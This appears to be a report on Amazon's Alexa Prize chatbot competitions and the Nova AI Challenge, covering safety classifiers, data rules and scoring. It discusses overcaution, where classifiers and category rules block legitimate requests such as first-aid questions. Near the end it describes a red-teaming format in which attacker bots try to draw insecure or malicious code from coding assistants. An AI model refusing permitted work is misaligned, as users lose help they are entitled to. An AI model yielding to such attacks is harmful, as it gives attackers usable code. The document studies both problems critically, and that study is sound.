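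Purdue University's team also tried to prevent wrong answers. In *BoilerBot*, Hu, Setpal and colleagues (2023) decided not to let large language models answer factual questions, because the models sometimes make things up and a wrong quantity or substitute can ruin a recipe. The same mistake could also make someone ill. Their bot sent factual questions to Amazon's Neural Response Generator, a service in CoBot, and used the answer only if the service had high confidence in it. Otherwise it told the user to look for a more reliable source. Judging by its name, the service also seems to have used a neural network to write its answers. The students may therefore still have risked invented answers, this time from Amazon's model, with the confidence threshold as their main protection.

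Not all of Amazon's safety tools were available outside the competition. When the Glasgow team later released an open-source version of its system, it replaced the Harmful and Unauthorized Task Classifier with a simple word list as a placeholder and left a trained classifier for future work. Researchers who adopted the system would have had to build their own safety classifier or rely on the word list, which was even simpler than TacoBot's method.

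### The cost to legitimate users

BoilerBot's team first used a neural network to detect hazardous requests, but it also blocked safe ones and made the bot worse to use. The students then screened their collection of wikiHow articles instead, removing unsuitable ones by keyword and reviewing the remaining 30,000 by hand. A request to "build a bomb in Minecraft", a video game, still set off an alert. The team concluded that engineering alone could not solve the problem.

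Amazon doesn't report how many legitimate requests its classifier blocked, but the F1 of 97 for good requests allows a rough estimate. If nearly everything it labelled good was good (precision close to 100%), recall was about 94%, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 6% of legitimate requests, or one in 17. If precision and recall were equal, the figure would be 3%. Either rate would be noticeable in a service that people used mostly for cooking.

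The categories can also block ordinary questions when the classifier makes no mistakes. A cook who cuts a finger and asks how to stop the bleeding is asking a medical question, and someone who asks whether a new deck needs a permit is asking a legal one. Both questions arise naturally from the tasks TaskBots were meant to help with. Under a strict reading of Amazon's rule, the bot would have to refuse the injured cook, although Amazon had good reason to keep student software from giving medical advice.

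The harm from a false alarm depends on what the bot does next. TacoBot ended the session, so a user whose harmless request resembled a dangerous one lost the conversation. Offering a helpline number to someone joking about a burnt cake wastes a few seconds, whereas failing to offer it to someone in danger could contribute to a death. It would therefore make sense to flag possible suicidal requests much more readily than legal or financial ones, even if that causes more false alarms. Macro-F1 can't show whether a classifier makes this trade-off well, because the F1 for each category counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed request.

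### SimBot's simulated robot

A SimBot acted only inside a simulated office and laboratory, so it could not injure anyone by dropping or heating something. Shi and colleagues list 336 kinds of object in this environment, with properties such as breakable, heatable and "infectable". A user could tell the robot to burn down the office, but the robot could only choose from the actions Amazon had built into the simulator. Amazon also wrote the missions, so a user who followed the game had no reason to ask for anything dangerous.

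Users could still say anything, and Shi and colleagues report that commands were often incomplete, ambiguous or "completely out-of-domain". To handle such commands, most teams worked out what the user wanted and which objects were involved, then converted this into actions the robot could perform. Some also used common-sense knowledge about objects to rule out unlikely actions. These methods would have blocked some absurd commands, but the teams developed them to make the robot more accurate, not safer.

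Amazon's software kit listed a third-party profanity filter as an optional tool for teams. Before each SimBot's public release, Amazon also assessed how it handled inappropriate interactions. The overview paper doesn't report the results, how often users made offensive or dangerous requests, or how the robots responded.

It measures performance by user ratings and by mission success, the share of missions completed. Neither can substitute for a safety measure. Across the ten teams, average ratings in the semifinals had a correlation of 0.92 with mission success, where 1 would be a perfect match. Users apparently rated a robot mainly on whether it completed the mission, so a team whose robot occasionally said something offensive might have scored almost as well.

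Safety does not seem to have been a leading concern for every team either. In the abstract of *KnowledgeBot*, their paper on a Virginia Tech SimBot, Liu, Shen and colleagues name three challenges for robot assistants: the huge variety of tasks, the reasoning and vision needed to act, and natural interaction with people. Safety is not among them, although an abstract has room for only a team's main themes.

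A simulator is a good place to test whether a robot acts safely, because the robot's mistakes hurt nobody. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, 2026) used simulated household tasks to test eleven recent AI models on six types of kitchen hazard. The models were much better at identifying a hazard when asked about it than at reducing the risk when they had to plan a robot's actions. A robot that checked users' requests as TaskBot did could therefore still carry out a harmless request in a dangerous way.

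## How did the prize shape academic research?

The Alexa Prize gave university laboratories money, computing and live users on a scale they could rarely arrange themselves. In return, Amazon chose the problems, set the scoring and kept control of the conversations.

### Grants, prizes and users

In 2016 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, offered up to ten teams $100,000 each, along with free computing and Alexa devices. The grants grew in later years. The best team would win $500,000, and its university would get another $1 million if the bot could hold a good conversation for 20 minutes. Sounding Board, the first winner, averaged about 10 minutes.

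For the SimBot Challenge, Amazon offered $250,000 to the university of each team it chose at the start and $200,000 for each team that joined later. Amazon intended the money to support the equivalent of two full-time students and one month of the faculty adviser's salary. The university could spend up to 35% on administration, which left at least $162,500 of the larger grant for research. The first prize was $500,000, twice the larger grant, and the other prizes were $100,000 and $50,000. Each winning team's students split its prize equally, and their advisers got none of the prize money.

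Amazon's engineers also took on work that would have taken up students' time. Johnston and colleagues rebuilt part of CoBot for the 2023 SocialBots so that a team could release a change in under 5 minutes instead of 20. They estimate this saved 195 days of development during the competition.

The prize gave university teams an audience that would have been hard to buy. According to Amazon, nearly 3 million US customers talked to the 2017 bots for a total of more than 162,000 hours. That is well over twice the figure Gabriel and colleagues give for 2018, so the audience did not grow every year. Looking back on the prize in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) name live data and competition between universities as the two main attractions for teams.

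### Datasets and software for everyone else

Hakkani-Tür helped to create two public datasets that researchers could use without entering a competition. In both, the conversations are between paid workers.

The first, Topical-Chat, came out in 2019. It addresses a common weakness of chatbots, which is that they produce vague replies because they have no facts to draw on. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023), in *Topical-Chat*, a paper with Hakkani-Tür as the last of eight authors, explain how they built it:

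1. They counted what users had mentioned to bots in an earlier socialbot competition, and picked 300 popular subjects across eight topics, such as films, sports and politics.
2. For each subject they collected the opening of its Wikipedia article and 8 to 10 fun facts from Reddit. They added 3,088 Washington Post articles, after removing any with profane language.
3. They paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each worker something to read. Some pairs got the same material. In others, each worker had facts that the partner lacked, so that both had something to tell.
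4. The pairs chatted for at least 20 turns. The workers labelled the mood of their own messages and the source they had used, and rated their partner's messages.

This produced 11,319 conversations. The researchers then trained models on them, and people scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how well it used a supplied fact. Human replies averaged 1.92. A model given no facts scored 0.08, and one given facts scored 0.63, but the share of comprehensible replies fell from 87% to 78%. The test was also easier than live conversation, because the researchers picked the fact for the model by comparing the candidates with the real human reply, which a live bot would not have.

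Amazon gave the teams in the third SocialBot competition a reply generator trained on the Topical-Chat dataset, as a fallback for when their own systems had no reply. Hakkani-Tür also mentions a version of Topical-Chat with simulated speech-recognition errors. Other researchers used the dataset mainly for evaluation. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) describes an academic dialogue competition whose organisers tested systems on it because they knew of no larger public dataset of its kind. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) uses human ratings of 360 replies to Topical-Chat conversations to test how well language models can rate replies.

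The second dataset is TEACh, which SimBot teams used in their offline phase. Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) paired workers as a "Commander" and a "Follower" in a simulated home. The Commander knew the task and could look up where things were, but only the Follower could touch them, so the two had to coordinate by typing. Making coffee took about 8 messages on average and preparing breakfast about 28. The sessions include mistakes and the messages that corrected them, which a computer-generated demonstration would lack.

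The workers completed 3,320 of 4,365 sessions, and 3,047 went into the dataset. The collection cost $105,000, or about $34 for each session kept. Padmakumar and colleagues used the dataset to set three tests for models. In the first, a model must carry on from a conversation in progress. In the second, it must work out all the Follower's actions from the full dialogue, and in the third, it must play both parts. Amazon used the first test to screen SimBot teams, which had to beat a model Amazon supplied.

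Amazon also built Alexa Arena, the simulator in which the SimBots worked. *Dialogue with Robots* (2024), a set of proposals for research on spoken interaction with robots, lists it among existing benchmarks, with 3,000 tasks and 46,000 instructions and dialogues written or labelled by people.

The University of Glasgow's GRILL team also released software. *GRILLBot* (2022) introduces the Open Assistant Toolkit, built from the core of the bot that won the first TaskBot Challenge, and the team followed it with *Open Assistant Toolkit -- version 2* (2024). Other laboratories could then build a cooking assistant without Amazon's help, but they did not get all of Amazon's components, as with the missing harm classifier.

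### What teams could not share

Hakkani-Tür had argued that research on conversation lacked data from real users. The prize collected huge amounts of such data, but Topical-Chat and TEACh took little from it beyond the list of 300 subjects.

Amazon's SimBot rules allowed team members to share interaction data only with one another and their faculty adviser. They could use it only to build and run their bot in the competition and, afterwards, to run that bot or a related one as an ordinary Alexa service. If Amazon asked, they had to return or destroy the data, including any summaries and excerpts. A student who left the university had to do so immediately.

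Amazon had a good reason to restrict the data, because people talk to Alexa at home and a transcript can identify them even without their names. The limits on publication are harder to justify by privacy alone. Any paper beyond the one the competition required needed Amazon's written approval. Amazon could demand changes to protect "confidential or other sensitive information", and the rules set no conditions under which it had to approve a paper. A study of a SimBot's safety failures would also have needed approval, though the rule does not show that Amazon ever refused it.

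Every SimBot team had to write a technical article with enough detail for other researchers to replicate the work, and Amazon had to publish it. Companies usually disclose less about their products. With such an article, an outsider could rebuild a team's safety filter and test it on new sentences.

Outsiders could not check how the filter had performed on Alexa users, because the article could not include interaction data. Amazon's TaskBot classifier did far worse on real requests than on prepared examples, so a replication on invented sentences could be badly misleading about safety. Outsiders can use the published articles to check a team's method, but they have to trust its results with live users.

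Amazon could have narrowed this gap without releasing any transcripts by running outsiders' classifiers on the private data. It had already run an open test in the SimBot offline phase, which had a public leaderboard and accepted entries from teams that Amazon had not selected.

### From scripts to language models

In the first TaskBot Challenge, most teams controlled the conversation with hand-written rules, because they had no recorded TaskBot conversations to learn from. Gottardi and colleagues describe team GRILL's design as a set of stages, such as planning the task, doing it and saying goodbye. A trained model chose the next action based on the current stage and what the user had said. The students wrote 50 examples for this model and expanded them to more than 600. One team, QuakerBot, already used GPT-3 to interpret requests and answer questions.

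SocialBot teams had used language models for longer, but in a supporting role. From 2019 Amazon gave them a reply generator based on GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI. Some teams used the generator only when nothing else worked. By 2023 they could use a version of Amazon's own Alexa Teacher Model with 20 billion parameters, and several added open models such as Vicuna and Falcon. By then, teams let a language model direct the conversation as well as write the replies.

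The same thing happened in the second TaskBot Challenge. In Amazon's *Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge 2 winner announced*, Michael Johnston, who led the scientists and engineers supporting the prize, calls this the year's most impressive advance and the main reason the best bots sounded natural.

Johnston and colleagues present this change as part of a trend that had already taken over the whole field, not one the prize started. The students could add experience of making large models work by voice, where users will not wait long for an answer. In *GRILLBot In Practice*, Fischer, Mackie and colleagues (2024) recommend combining large models with small specialised ones for the steps that must be fast.

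The move from scripts and keyword lists to language models both helped and hurt safety. A language model can understand a strangely worded request that a keyword list would miss. But before release, a team can't read everything a language model might write, as it could with a script.

### How much did the bots improve?

User ratings rose in both of the newer challenges, from 2.7 to 3.23 out of 5 over 24 weeks for the TaskBot finalists and from 3.0 to 3.9 over 22 weeks for the SimBot finalists. The rating questions differed, so the two rises cannot be compared. Amazon was also improving the service, for example by adding video and a welcome screen to TaskBot, so the students' work does not explain all of the increase.

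Only 16% of TaskBot users said they had completed their task, and some of those may not have. Their conversations averaged 5.5 turns on the instructions, fewer than the steps in a typical recipe. Gottardi and colleagues suggest that many people were just browsing.

Shi and colleagues tested the SimBots on five new missions and on the missions the teams had been able to practise. They ran the same test on the baseline robot that Amazon had given every team at the start.

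| Share of missions completed | Familiar missions | New missions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten teams | 45% | 47% |
| Finalists | 53% | 55% |
| Amazon's baseline | 45% | 55% |

Everyone did better on the new missions, so these may have been easier, but the finalists' lead over the baseline disappeared. Much of their advantage may have come from tuning their robots to particular missions, which would please users but give other researchers little to reuse.

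### Did the ranking favour engagement over safety?

Safety was only a condition of entry, so teams had good reason to concentrate on pleasing users, and some of their inventions reflect this. The Lisbon team's TaskBot, TWIZ, put trivia into its recipes and turned its questions about what the user wanted to cook into a guessing game. Another TaskBot, Howdy Y'all, predicted the user's rating during the conversation and apologised if the prediction was low.

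The SimBot application form had a similar emphasis. Amazon asked applicants how they would make the experience engaging and how they wanted users to feel at the end. It also asked about technical challenges and "risks", but had no separate question about keeping users safe. The judges chose teams for their scientific contribution, technical merit, novelty and ability to carry out the plan.

In 2023 Amazon added a second SocialBot prize, for scientific innovation, but did not add one for safety. The new prize gave teams a reason to do work that users might not notice.

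Participants' remarks are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because Amazon chose which remarks to include in its own announcement. In Amazon's article on the second TaskBot Challenge, the students and advisers talk about creativity, natural conversation and better models, and none of them mentions safety.

Engagement and safety do not always conflict. Users gave higher ratings to conversations in which Thaurus let them vent, and a bot that insults people will presumably get lower ratings. The ranking fails when users cannot see the danger, since someone may give five stars to a friendly but wrong answer about allergens. Teams still worked on such problems, but the scoring probably pulled effort towards engagement. The published results don't show how much more safety research the teams would have done under different rules.

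### The Nova AI Challenge

The SimBot finals took place on 3 May 2023, and the finals of the fifth SocialBot competition on 2 August. The second TaskBot Challenge ran the same year. By 2025, Sahai and colleagues described the Alexa Prize as something Amazon "previously ran".

Amazon's next university competition, the Nova AI Challenge, has been presented as an attempt to keep what had worked in the prize. CTU (2025), Alquist's university in Prague, goes further and treats the two as one competition under different names. The subject was new, however, because teams worked on AI assistants that write software. The aim was to stop these assistants from producing insecure code or helping with cyberattacks.

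Sahai and colleagues wanted to keep the competition and its steady supply of new conversations without the risk of showing live users unsafe replies, so they replaced the users with other teams' bots. Five teams built coding assistants and five built automated attackers. In each tournament, every attacker faced every assistant in 200 conversations of up to five exchanges, producing 5,000 scored conversations.

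An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote code with a security flaw or helped with a malicious request. A program checked the code for flaws, and three security experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request. To save the experts from reading every line, the rules counted any code written in response to a malicious request as a failure by the assistant, even if the code was harmless. The scores therefore overstate how often an assistant gave an attacker something useful.

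The assistants now competed on safety. An assistant could have defended itself perfectly by refusing everything, so Amazon also tested how useful each one was and cut its score sharply if it had become less useful than the model it started from. The TaskBot rankings had no comparable direct penalty for blocking too much.

The new format also removes the privacy objection to publishing transcripts, since no customers take part. But outsiders would still have trouble repeating the results, because the assistants ran on a model that Amazon built for the competition and shared only under strict controls.

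The finals of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge took place in California on 26 and 27 June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reports that the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had the best defenders and Purdue University the best attackers. Hakkani-Tür teaches at Illinois, but that alone does not show that she was involved with its team. Lisbon's TWIZ group, which had won the second TaskBot Challenge, returned as RedTWIZ and placed second. CMU Portugal's *Team RedTWIZ Wins 2nd Place in Global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists Rafael Ferreira, who had led the cooking bot, among its members.

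For 2026, Amazon moved on to assistants that can modify and extend whole web applications, with ten teams again divided between building the assistants and attacking them. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six rounds from March to August, a final in September and an announcement of the winners in October. Each team is to publish a paper on its methods and findings.
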